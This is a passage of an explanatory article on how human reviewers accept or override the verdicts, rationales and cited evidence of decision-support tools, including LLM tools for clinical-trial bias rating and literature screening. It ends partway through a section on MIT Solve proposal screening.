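# Human override of automated judgments: how reviewers disagree with decision-support tools and what is done with the disagreement

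## What a reviewer can change in an automated judgment

Human override of automated judgments means letting a person accept or replace a conclusion that software has reached about a case. Such programs, called decision-support tools, now rate clinical trials, warn doctors about drug interactions, score families for risk and grade school essays. Many newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and produce text, so they can attach written reasons and quotations to a conclusion.

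A reviewer is the person who sees a tool's output and has the power to change it. Organisations appoint reviewers mainly to catch the tool's mistakes, and sometimes because the law requires a human decision. Psychologists were already using simulated aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s to study whether reviewers catch these mistakes. Most recent work comes from computer science, where the goal is usually called appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow a tool when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong.

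### A grant application and its verdict

Suppose a foundation pays for village wells, but only if the applicant shows who will repair them after the grant runs out. A cooperative applies for a grant for twelve wells. The foundation's tool returns a three-part output on the forty-page application. The verdict, the tool's conclusion about the case, is "does not meet the repair requirement". The rationale, the written reasons for the verdict, is that the budget ends with construction and the application names nobody responsible for repairs. The cited evidence, the passages the tool gives in support, is a budget table on page 9 and a sentence on page 14 about villagers looking after the pumps. In an annex, the reviewer finds a letter in which the district council promises to pay a mechanic for ten years.

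So the verdict is wrong, but much of its support is correct. The budget does end with construction, and the sentence does appear on page 14. Half of the rationale is wrong because the cited evidence is missing a page. A reviewer who can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot record which parts are right or where the error came from.

Sound verdicts can also rest on poor reasons. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs pick the better of two answers and give a brief rationale. Among correct verdicts on a set of hard items, the rationale identified the actual error in the worse answer in 83.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.4% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fluent rationale does not show that a verdict is sound, either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve LLMs with human annotators in seven languages and found that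 the models could produce rationales consistent with their own verdicts even when those verdicts went against the humans' preferences.

The grant reviewer has several things she can do, and the tool's designers learn something different from each.

A reviewer can accept the judgment. This is usually the most common action and the least informative, because designers cannot tell whether she read the annex or accepted without reading it. Acceptance can also hide an objection. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) discusses "weak acceptance", where a person agrees with the prediction but finds the explanation faulty.

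The reviewer can override the verdict by replacing it with a different one. Designers can then count the original verdict as an error or use the corrected label for retraining. But they do not know where the error arose, and the possible faults need very different repairs. The software may never have processed the annex, or it may have processed it under instructions that set a stricter test than the foundation intended.

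If the council's promise had instead lapsed last year, the verdict would be correct, though for a reason the tool did not give. The reviewer would keep "does not meet" and rewrite the rationale, and a log that stored only verdicts would show plain agreement. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) treats this as a separate case in training machine-learning systems. It classes predictions as right for the right reasons, wrong for the wrong reasons, or right for the wrong reasons, and in the last case the user supplies an "explanation correction" in addition to the label. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) keeps this scheme and describes how a training penalty could push a model towards the right reasons. Both works treat the explanation of a wrong prediction as simply wrong and ask for no correction of it. In the original well application,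 that would discard the half of the rationale that was true.

Rejecting a piece of evidence is more specific still. The reviewer might strike out the sentence on page 14 because it concerns cleaning, and leave the verdict supported only by the budget table. Designers learn that the tool retrieved an irrelevant passage or, if the quotation appears nowhere in the application, that the tool fabricated it. If the reviewer can also add the council's letter, designers learn what the tool missed.

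Finally, she can refer the case to someone else, such as a lawyer who knows whether the council's letter is binding. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists overwriting outputs, stopping the system, and bringing in other people, such as developers who can adapt it, among an overseer's powers. A referral shows that the case is hard, that the requirement is vague, or that this reviewer lacks the knowledge to settle it. It does not show that the tool erred, so a designer who groups referrals with overrides will mistake the reviewer's doubt for an error by the tool.

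*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. It describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Intervention requires the opportunity and resources to stop, override or modify the system's output. The grant reviewer monitored well when she found the letter, but how much of what she found reaches the designers depends on the buttons available to her.

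There is some evidence that the extra feedback is useful. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which participants who rejected a model's prediction tended to rate its explanation higher when the prediction was correct. If this held generally, an override would be more likely to be mistaken when the reviewer rated the explanation highly. However, the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

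### When the reviewer sees the verdict

A reviewer can work with the same tool in three ways. In verdict-first review, she sees the application and the tool's verdict together. In commit-first review, she reads the application and records a judgment, then sees the verdict and may revise. In blind review, she judges the case without seeing the verdict, and someone compares her judgment with the tool's afterwards.

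Verdict-first review is cheap, but an acceptance under it does not reveal whether the tool influenced anyone, since the reviewer might have reached the same conclusion alone. Commit-first review separates the two, up to a point. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nothing about reliance follows from a case in which the person's first judgment already matched the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may cling to their initial guess, and that many real workplaces have no step in which a human decides before the tool comes in. (Whether early commitment protects a reviewer from bad advice is something researchers have tested in medical diagnosis.)

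Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them, people made an initial decision before seeing the advice. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from experiments that use an order of work many offices do not.

Blind review requires a full second reading of every case, so few organisations could afford it for routine work. It is useful as a standard, because a judgment made without seeing the tool's verdict can be used to check both the tool and the reviewers who did see the verdict.

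### Counting good and bad overrides

In a hypothetical example, a tool judges 1,000 applications as "meets" or "does not meet" and is right on 900. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check all 1,000 and override 80 verdicts. The tool is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts or overrides its verdict, so every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Tool right (900) | Tool wrong (100) |
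|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Right verdict stands: Ana 870, Ben 840 | Error stands: Ana 50, Ben 80 |
| Reviewer overrides | Right verdict spoiled: Ana 30, Ben 60 | Error corrected: Ana 50, Ben 20 |

Ana ends with 920 correct decisions, or 92%. Ben ends with 860, or 86%, and the foundation would have done better without him.

Three measures describe the difference between Ana and Ben. The override rate is the share of all verdicts that a reviewer overrides, and it is 8% for both. Override precision is the share of overrides in which the reviewer was right and the tool wrong: 50 of 80 for Ana (62.5%) and 20 of 80 for Ben (25%). The catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong verdicts that the reviewer overrides, which is 50% for Ana and 20% for Ben. Neither precision nor catch rate is enough on its own to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who overrides only one verdict, correctly, has perfect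 precision but a catch rate of 1%, while one who overrides everything catches every error but has a precision of 10%. Measuring precision requires rechecking only the overridden cases, but measuring the catch rate also requires checking the accepted cases for missed errors.

The break-even point follows from simple bookkeeping, which Schoeffer and colleagues set out in general form. The tool's accuracy consists of the right verdicts that the reviewer accepts plus the right verdicts that she spoils. Final accuracy consists of the right verdicts she accepts plus the errors she corrects. Subtract one from the other and the accepted verdicts drop out:

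final accuracy − tool accuracy = errors corrected − right verdicts spoiled

with everything expressed as a share of all cases. Write *r* for the override rate and *p* for override precision. The errors corrected are then *rp* and the verdicts spoiled *r*(1 − *p*), so the change in accuracy is *r*(2*p* − 1). It is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. For Ana the formula gives 0.08 × 0.25, a gain of two points, and for Ben 0.08 × (−0.5), a loss of four.

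Getting more than half of overrides right is difficult when most of the tool's verdicts are right. Reversing 80 of these verdicts at random would correct about 8 errors and overturn 72 right verdicts, lowering accuracy to 83.6%. Ben's overrides are right 25% of the time, two and a half times the chance rate, but they still lower accuracy. To raise accuracy, the rate at which a reviewer overrides wrong verdicts, divided by the rate at which they override right ones, must exceed the tool's ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones, here 9 to 1. Ana overrides 50% of the wrong verdicts and 3.3% of the right ones, a ratio of 15. Ben's ratio is 3. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so a reviewer who once improved accuracy can start to lower it when the tool improves, even if the reviewer's own ratio stays the same.

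There is also a limit to how many verdicts a reviewer can usefully override. If a tool is 90% accurate, only 10% of its verdicts are wrong, so a reviewer who overrides more than 20% must reverse more correct verdicts than wrong ones, which lowers accuracy. Below that limit, the override rate alone is a poor guide to final accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a reviewer overrides 30% of the verdicts of a tool with 70% accuracy, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

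The one-half rule assumes that there are only two possible verdicts, so reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. If the foundation's tool chose between "fund", "defer" and "reject", a reviewer could replace one wrong verdict with another, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Overriding would then improve accuracy whenever corrections outnumbered spoiled verdicts, even at a precision below one half. The rule also weighs all mistakes equally. With two verdicts, if spoiling a right one does three times the harm that a correction undoes, precision has to exceed three quarters.

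Reviewers can make decisions less accurate by overriding a tool. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them professional dealers, whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with advice from an LLM. Three automotive experts who had not seen the advice determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, correcting wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and rejecting right advice in 20.8%. About 32% of overrides were therefore correct, and final accuracy was roughly 64%. Participants who also saw written explanations were slightly more accurate. They accepted right advice more often (74.6% of the time against 69.9%) but showed no detectable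 change in how often they overrode wrong advice. The gain came from following the tool more, which improves accuracy when the tool is mostly right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes defining how often a person follows a recommendation separately from how well she tells the situations apart.

### Following too much and following too little

In two cells of the table, the final verdict is wrong because the reviewer either left an error in place or changed a correct verdict. These cells correspond loosely to two tendencies that psychologists have named, though each name implies more than a wrong outcome.

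Automation bias means relying on a tool's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. An error of commission occurs when the person acts on a wrong output. In a 1992 flight-simulator study, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. An error of omission occurs when the person fails to act because the tool gave no alert. The grant reviewer would make this error if she let through a budget table that did not add up because the tool had not flagged it. If the cooperative had forgotten to attach the council's letter, a reviewer who accepted the tool's verdict would have been wrong, but this would not be automation bias because she had no evidence contradicting the verdict.

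Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the reviewer never consults contradicting evidence that is within easy reach, such as an annex she does not open. In the strong form, she knows the evidence and follows the tool anyway. For example, she reads the letter, thinks the requirement is met, and rejects the application because the tool did. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgment. The remedies would presumably differ too, since a screen that brings up the annex helps only a reviewer who had not looked at it.

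Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI advice, the pathologists gave up their own assessment for the tool's. The change made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as bias. They consider the objection that an unsure pathologist may be rational to defer to a good tool. They answer that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the tool's actual reliability warrants, however confident the user feels.

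That seems right as a definition, but it does not show that the 38 cases meet it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by outcome, so that accepting wrong advice is always over-reliance, and grading it by strategy, so that accepting advice is appropriate whenever the tool can be expected to do better than the person. Graded by strategy, some of the 38 might be sensible decisions that turned out badly, but we would need to know how the tool performs on images like those to tell. Jovchevski and colleagues' other example does include this kind of information. An invented loan officer defers to a credit score although he knows that its training data underrepresent people with irregular incomes, such as the applicant in front of him.

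Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a tool's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. Experiments have found it particularly after people have seen the tool make a mistake. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that researchers have observed both aversion and its reverse, "algorithm appreciation", in different settings. A single spoiled verdict does not prove aversion. Ben's 60 would count as aversion only if Ben would do worse than the tool when working alone.

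*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both failings in one experiment. The subjects were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and a comparison group of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer, which makes this a commit-first design. The experiment randomized whether the recommendation was right.

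In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the authors' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups were about equally likely to reject correct advice, which the authors coded as algorithm aversion. The cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%.

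The aversion figures probably overstate how often people rejected advice, perhaps by a lot. Kahn and colleagues count a person as following advice only if she switches her answer to match it. The 516 cadet trials in their table are about as many as all the easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy trials each, AI advice in about 44% of them), so the count appears to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was correct and the advice agreed with it. Nobody switches in such trials, so they are coded as rejected advice. For the same reason, their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful. The automation bias counts do not have this problem, since with two possible answers a switch to the wrong one always means giving up the right one. They cover only errors of commission, because the design gave nobody a chance to react to a silent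 tool. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of military training and exposure to AI, but they say they cannot prove it, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

### Where nobody can say who was right

These calculations require ground truth, an independent standard by which a verdict is right or wrong. There is one for whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but experts who read the same cooperative's plan for its wells may honestly disagree about whether it is good enough to fund. Results arrive years later, and only for funded applications.

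An obvious substitute is the judgment of a panel, but it works only as well as the panel agrees. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people score how comprehensively LLMs reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Three LLMs scoring the same texts reached 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, so their consistency was apparently not a sign that they had found the standard the humans were missing. The actual court outcomes did not help either, since the reasoning behind correct predictions was about as comprehensive as the reasoning behind wrong ones. A panel's standard can also change with its members. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called two answers equally natural in 2.5% of the Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of the French ones.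 The answers differed between languages, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

Without ground truth, the foundation can't sort cases into the table's columns, so it can't calculate override precision or the catch rate. It can still use the rows to count how often each reviewer overrides, but this doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben, since both override at a rate of 8%.

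## Judging the quality of clinical trials: editing the verdict and its quoted evidence

A systematic review collects the studies on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and works out what they show together. Reviewers must also decide how far to trust each study. Even a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, can give misleading results. If the staff who enrol patients can guess the next assignment, they may steer healthier people towards the new drug, and the trial will overstate its benefit. Reviewers call the danger of such distortions the risk of bias.

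Reviewers most often rate a trial's risk of bias with a form from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. In the 2011 version, they rate the risk as "low", "high" or "unclear" in each of several domains. These include how the trial produced its random sequence, whether it concealed upcoming assignments, and whether patients, staff and the people measuring outcomes knew who was getting which treatment. A 2019 revision divides the domains into 22 narrower questions. Normally two reviewers rate each trial separately and then settle their differences.

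Reviewers may have many differences to settle. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates of agreement between human reviewers that range from 16% to 81%. Because the ratings are so subjective, reviewers are asked on the form to support each one, usually with words copied from the article. If a reviewer rates concealment "low risk" and quotes a sentence about sealed envelopes, a colleague can check the rating against that sentence and dispute whether envelopes are enough.

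### RobotReviewer and the 2019 user study

The quotations also proved useful for training software. RobotReviewer, an open-source program from the mid-2010s, rates four of the domains. Its developers took past ratings from Cochrane's database, matched each one to the full article, and searched the article for the words the reviewer had quoted. This gave them roughly 3,000 to 12,000 labelled articles per domain. The matching was noisy because reviewers copy quotations imperfectly and software garbles text when it reads PDFs. Two machine-learning models trained on these examples rate a new article and pick out the sentences that most strongly support the rating. To simplify the task, the developers merged the "high" and "unclear" ratings into one category.

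The screen shows the article on the left, with the supporting passages highlighted, and the ratings on the right. Clicking a rating brings up its passages. The reviewer can change the rating, delete a highlight or mark other text, so she can correct the verdict and the cited evidence separately.

Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, tested this interface on 41 volunteers, most of whom had worked on several systematic reviews. Each rated four articles in random order, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions already filled in and two without. The assisted articles produced 328 ratings (41 people, two articles, four domains), and volunteers kept the suggested rating in 301 of them, just under 92%. They changed the highlights more often, leaving 202 of the 328 sets alone (62%), editing 113 in part and replacing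 13 altogether. In at least 99 cases, then, a volunteer corrected the evidence but kept the rating.

Assisted articles took 755 seconds on average and unassisted articles took 824, a saving of 8%. The study's headline figure of a 25% saving comes from a statistical model that compares each person's assisted and unassisted times on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very long sessions.

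The high acceptance rate does not show that the ratings were accurate, because Soboczenski and colleagues compared the suggestions only with the volunteers' final answers, not with an independent standard. Some of the 301 accepted ratings may be unnoticed mistakes, and some of the 27 overrides may have replaced a correct rating with a wrong one. The researchers argue that the volunteers checked properly, since they edited over a third of the highlights and still spent more than 12 minutes on each article. This is some evidence against careless clicking, but a reviewer can edit the highlights without looking for what they leave out. One volunteer saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text". In the well application, for example, the decisive letter was in an annex that the tool had not cited.

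The study did not record why volunteers rejected a highlight, though their comments afterwards give some idea. One felt that RobotReviewer had found the correct text but put it under the wrong domain. Six asked for separate "high" and "unclear" options, and four wanted a box for notes.

### How many of the accepted ratings were right?

*The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* reports that RobotReviewer and human raters agreed 65% of the time on average, while pairs of humans agreed 79% of the time. Both figures are well below 92%, but they come from other articles and other raters, so the gap does not measure the tool's influence. The gap would be consistent with people accepting ratings they would not have given themselves. That may do little harm in borderline cases where another competent reviewer could have given the same rating.

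Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tried RobotReviewer in two real reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. They wanted to compare it with manual work, but neither project leader was interested in a manual group, so the team randomized 23 trials between two versions of the software and added three more without randomizing. Six reviewers, instructed to read the tool's ratings, accepted 133 of its 160 ratings (83%). When pairs of reviewers met to agree on final ratings, they kept 130 of 160 individual human ratings (81%). Jardim and colleagues conclude that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any one reviewer.

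That conclusion is probably too generous. The tool had two categories and the people had three, so a colleague could correct a person, but not the tool, for choosing "high" over "unclear", as the researchers acknowledge. The people who agreed on the final ratings had also seen the tool's ratings, so their consensus is a poor independent standard. Almost half of the corrections to the tool (13 of 27) concerned whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received the treatment. Reviewers corrected each other less often in that domain than in any other, so the tool seems to have had a problem there that people did not share.

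Less experienced reviewers used the quoted passages to find the right part of the article, while experienced reviewers found the extra text distracting. The less experienced pair also thought that disagreeing with the tool might have led them to discuss the rating categories more thoroughly.

*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), a randomized trial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, compared assisted with manual assessment. Seven review teams assessed 145 studies, and for each study one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had filled in, while the other worked without it. Assessments were 88.8% accurate with the tool and 90.2% without it, a difference the trial had defined in advance as acceptable. Assisted assessments took 1.4 minutes less on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that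 the tool saved time. A reviewer's value depends on how many of the tool's errors they correct and how many of its correct verdicts they make wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't measure either separately.

In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues built TRoB-1, a small language model trained on 4,321 past ratings. Two experienced reviewers first settled the correct ratings for 161 items from 24 trials. Two clinicians who did not know those answers then worked through the same items. For each item, the clinician selected a relevant passage, and TRoB-1 returned a rating, a quotation from the passage and a short explanation. The clinician could then accept or revise this output.

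| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's ratings right before review | 119 of 161 (73.9%) | 118 of 161 (73.3%) |
| Wrong ratings corrected | 13 of 42 | 18 of 43 |
| Right ratings spoiled | 0 | 0 |
| Ratings right after review | 132 of 161 (82.0%) | 136 of 161 (84.5%) |

The starting figures differ because the clinicians chose different passages. Both clinicians improved on the tool, and neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but they caught only 31% and 42% of its errors.

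There are several possible reasons. Ratings of "unclear" remained the least accurate after review, and Li, Chen and colleagues suspect that trial reports often leave out the necessary details. TRoB-1 received only the passage the clinician had picked, so it could not use information from elsewhere in the article. The explanations may also have swayed the clinicians. Speed could be another factor. The first clinician verified 161 outputs in 52 minutes, or about 20 seconds each, not counting the time spent reading to select the passages.

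The study can't show whether the clinicians would have done better alone, because they didn't rate the trials without the tool. The two reviewers who set the standard worked without it and agreed on 149 of the 161 items (93%) before any discussion. The clinicians' final ratings matched each other on 124 (77%). The reference reviewers had more experience, had agreed on their criteria beforehand and could consult trial protocols, so the tool is only one possible cause of the difference. It is also only one possible cause of the difference in time. The clinicians needed 455 and 488 minutes in total, including the model's running time, while the reference reviewers needed 947 and 1,088.

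### Changing the answer and leaving the reasons

*ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the 2019 version of the Cochrane form. An LLM answers each question and writes a rationale, and the screen shows three paragraphs from the article as evidence. Reviewers can change the answer, edit the rationale, add paragraphs, and vote each paragraph up or down. The system keeps the original answer and rationale as well as the reviewer's version.

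Two reviewers used the tool on 276 reports of children's trials in early 2024, when it ran on the now long outdated GPT-3.5. They replaced 42.4% of the answers and edited 28.7% of the rationales. RobotReviewer's users had mostly kept the answer and corrected the evidence, while these reviewers changed the answer more often than the rationale. If both percentages cover the same questions, the reviewers replaced the answer but left the rationale unchanged for at least 13.7% of them. Some stored answers may therefore be paired with rationales that the model wrote for different answers. Training a new model on those pairs would teach it to give rationales that do not fit its answers.

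Of the 615 votes on evidence, 78% were positive, but more than four in five of the 3,370 paragraphs the system retrieved received no vote. A missing vote could mean that the reviewer agreed, did not care or never read the paragraph.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

All these tools show the verdict and its evidence together. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that separates the two at an earlier step, choosing which studies belong in a systematic review. When an LLM reads a full article, it must return a fixed structure containing a decision (include, exclude or maybe), a probability, a written reason, a category from the project's own list of exclusion reasons, and two to five passages, each with a verbatim quotation and a page number. The extension searches the PDF for the quotations and highlights them.

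The project's settings determine how much of this the human reviewer sees. With "none", she sees no evidence from the model. With "neutral", the default, she sees the passages in a single colour that doesn't show whether they count for or against inclusion, and the extension hides the decision and the probability. With "full", she sees everything. Kataoka and colleagues want reviewers to find the relevant passages quickly without learning the model's answer.

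The neutral setting is a compromise between blind and verdict-first review, and it probably loses some of the benefit of each. A reviewer may guess the verdict from which passages are highlighted, and the highlights still direct her attention. If the tool in the well example had highlighted the budget table and missed the council's letter, hiding its verdict would not have helped her find the letter. Kataoka and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full-text stage, and they report no comparison of the three settings, though they point out that the extension could be used to run one.

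### What a disagreement record should contain

The extension also keeps unusually detailed logs. Every decision by a person or a model gets a separate row with the reviewer, reason, time and software version. Another sheet stores the model's name and settings, the prompt, and a copy of the eligibility criteria. The extension flags cases where reviewers reached different decisions, or agreed to exclude a study but gave different reasons. If another reader settles the disagreement, that decision gets its own row.

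The model's name matters because an update can change the kind of mistake reviewers have to correct. Kataoka and colleagues ran several models on the same 1,993 records with the same instructions. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 96.1% of the relevant studies, and 53.4% of the studies it included were relevant. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found 88.9%, but 72.2% of the studies it included were relevant. If a team switched from the older model to the newer one halfway through a project, its reviewers would start restoring more wrongly excluded studies and removing fewer wrongly included ones. Without the model's name in the record, the team might think its reviewers had become more lenient.

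These tools suggest what a disagreement record should contain if someone is to work out later what went wrong:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The case and the exact text the tool received | Shows whether a missing page ever reached the tool |
| The wording of the criterion at the time | Separates a wrong answer from a changed question |
| Model, version, settings, prompt and time | Links a run of errors to a particular set-up |
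| The tool's original verdict, rationale and quotations, with page numbers | Preserves what the reviewer was responding to |
| What the reviewer could see, and any judgment she made beforehand | Helps to separate independent agreement from influence |
| The reviewer's identity, final verdict and rationale | Captures overrides, and right verdicts with wrong reasons |
| Passages kept, struck out or added | Shows what the tool misread or missed |
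| The reason for the change, as a category and in free text | Allows counting without losing the unusual cases |
| Any later ruling, with its author and basis | Helps to establish which side was right |

The extension covers much of this list, but it stores the display setting for the whole project, so a row in the decision log does not record what the reviewer could see at the time. The row also has no field for passages the reviewer rejected. ROBOTO2 is better on that point because it collects votes on individual paragraphs. Organisations need the same record for accepted verdicts, or at least for a random sample of them, to estimate the catch rate.

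### Sorting disagreements by cause

With enough detail, a team can ask why people and models disagree. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared human and LLM decisions on just over 1,000 papers from six reviews in software engineering. They sorted the disagreements into seven causes, and the counts in their table add up to 108. (Their text gives slightly lower totals for two of the causes.)

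In 36 cases, the largest group, the models inferred a topic that the abstract did not support. One review was about using AI to test software, for example, but the models included papers on testing AI. In 23 cases the paper was about a related topic or covered the review's topic only in passing. Another 19 were disagreements about what a term included. In one, a model decided that Volvo Trucks was not part of the software industry, but the researcher counted any company that develops software. In 13 cases the abstract left out information, and in eight the models gave too much weight to a keyword. Four cases came from the researchers' set-up, because their review required a paper to meet either of two criteria and the models sometimes required both.

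The researchers attributed the remaining five to human error, one of them tentatively. In the other four, people had left out a relevant paper and changed their minds after reading the model's rationale. The change of mind is useful but weak evidence of an error, because the rationale may have persuaded them even if their first decision was right.

The causes need different fixes. A clearer definition would help with Volvo Trucks. When a decision depends on two criteria, the model can judge each one separately and ordinary code can then combine the results correctly. One model often gave a correct rationale but the wrong decision, probably because the exclusion rule contained a negation ("The task studied is not a software development task"). In such cases, the reviewer should reverse the verdict and keep the reasons.

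Studying every decision in this way would take too long, but most decisions are easy. Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026), in *AISysRev*, describe the screening tool behind the taxonomy and a trial of it on 137 papers. They classed 113 papers as clear inclusions or exclusions and 24 as boundary cases, where the models often went wrong. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore recommend running several models and first checking the papers on which the models disagree. This finds unclear criteria efficiently but misses errors that the models share. In the review of AI for testing, both models wrongly included several of the same papers, and only a check of cases where the models agree would reveal such errors.

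### Rewriting the question

One remedy for disagreements caused by unclear wording is to change the wording. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, did this at Utrecht University with a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items. It assesses how well researchers report studies that group people by how they change over time, such as by whether their symptoms fade or persist. Five LLMs applied the checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that human experts had already rated.

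The disagreements clustered in certain items. Researchers in this field usually fit several statistical models with different numbers of groups, and under one item, raters checked whether the article reported the group sizes for each model. The LLMs often answered yes after finding the sizes for only some of the models, whereas the human raters required all of them. The team split this item into two, one about the final model and one about all the models tested. It also added examples to other items and, after consulting eight experts, settled on a revised list of 19 items.

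Agreement on the PTSD studies rose with the new checklist. The team measured it with kappa, where again 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa between each LLM and the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 with the old checklist and from 0.42 to 0.73 with the new one. A version of kappa that covers all six raters together rose from 0.41 to 0.60. That version was 0.60 and 0.61 in two further sets of studies, on school achievement and delinquency, but the team reports no results with the old checklist for those.

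It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better judgments. The team dropped four items, including one on which the LLMs had matched the human ratings only about 10% of the time. Dropping an item like that raises average agreement even if every other answer stays the same. The team also mapped the old human answers for the PTSD studies onto the new items instead of having people rate the studies again, so for some items the people and the models answered differently worded questions. If the old answer to a two-part question was "no", for example, the team could not tell from it which part had failed.

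The ranking of the studies gives another reason for doubt. van der Kuil and colleagues also compared how people and models ranked the PTSD studies by total score. The new checklist brought four of the LLMs closer to the human ranking. But for GPT-5 mini, which agreed best with the human ratings item by item, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.41 even as its kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73. The lower correlation matters if the checklist is meant to tell well-reported studies from badly reported ones.

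Changing the rule for combining judgments can also change agreement, even when the question and the judgments stay the same. In one of Mäntylä and colleagues' reviews, including a paper if either of two LLMs chose it would have given a kappa of 0.13. The researchers instead required all of three LLMs to choose the paper, and kappa was 0.77. They report that they changed the rule partly because one model performed poorly.

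Some of the Utrecht revisions look like improvements. Splitting the item on group sizes keeps everything the old item covered and shows which part an article fails. But deleting an item means the checklist measures less. One deleted item covered whether authors explained what kind of missing data they had, which a reader may still want to know. A fairer test would have new human raters apply both versions to the same studies and would compare agreement only on content that both versions cover. The foundation that pays for wells would face the same choice. It could raise agreement by asking only whether an application names somebody responsible for repairs, but it would no longer learn whether that person is likely to turn up.

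## Screening proposals at MIT Solve: what AI-written reasons do to overrides

In the studies of trial-rating tools, reviewers who had help saw the tool's rating together with its support, so those studies can't show how the support alone affects overrides. In 2024, a team from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve made the comparison needed to find out, showing the same verdict to some reviewers with a rationale and to others without one. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose.

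MIT Solve's 2024 health competition drew 531 proposals. Staff normally drop about half the proposals at a first screening and send the rest to outside judges. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 proposals at random for the experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* and had 228 people screen them. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, reviewed for it or had other ties to it. The other 156, the "community screeners", were 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a leadership programme for students from low-income families.

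MIT Solve's rubric has five criteria: (1) the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible; (2) there is at least a prototype; (3) the proposal addresses the competition's theme; (4) it relies on technology; and (5) it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. A proposal that fails any of these is rejected. Regular screeners told the researchers that they consider criteria 2 to 4 objective and criteria 1 and 5 matters of opinion.

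GPT-4, then a leading LLM, answered each question separately. It wrote a rationale of around 200 words and gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail, which produced 20 passes and 28 fails. They chose this cut-off so that more than half of the proposals would fail, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. A proposal could therefore fail even if the model gave it a 70% chance of meeting a criterion, and with a lower cut-off some of the overrides would have been agreements.

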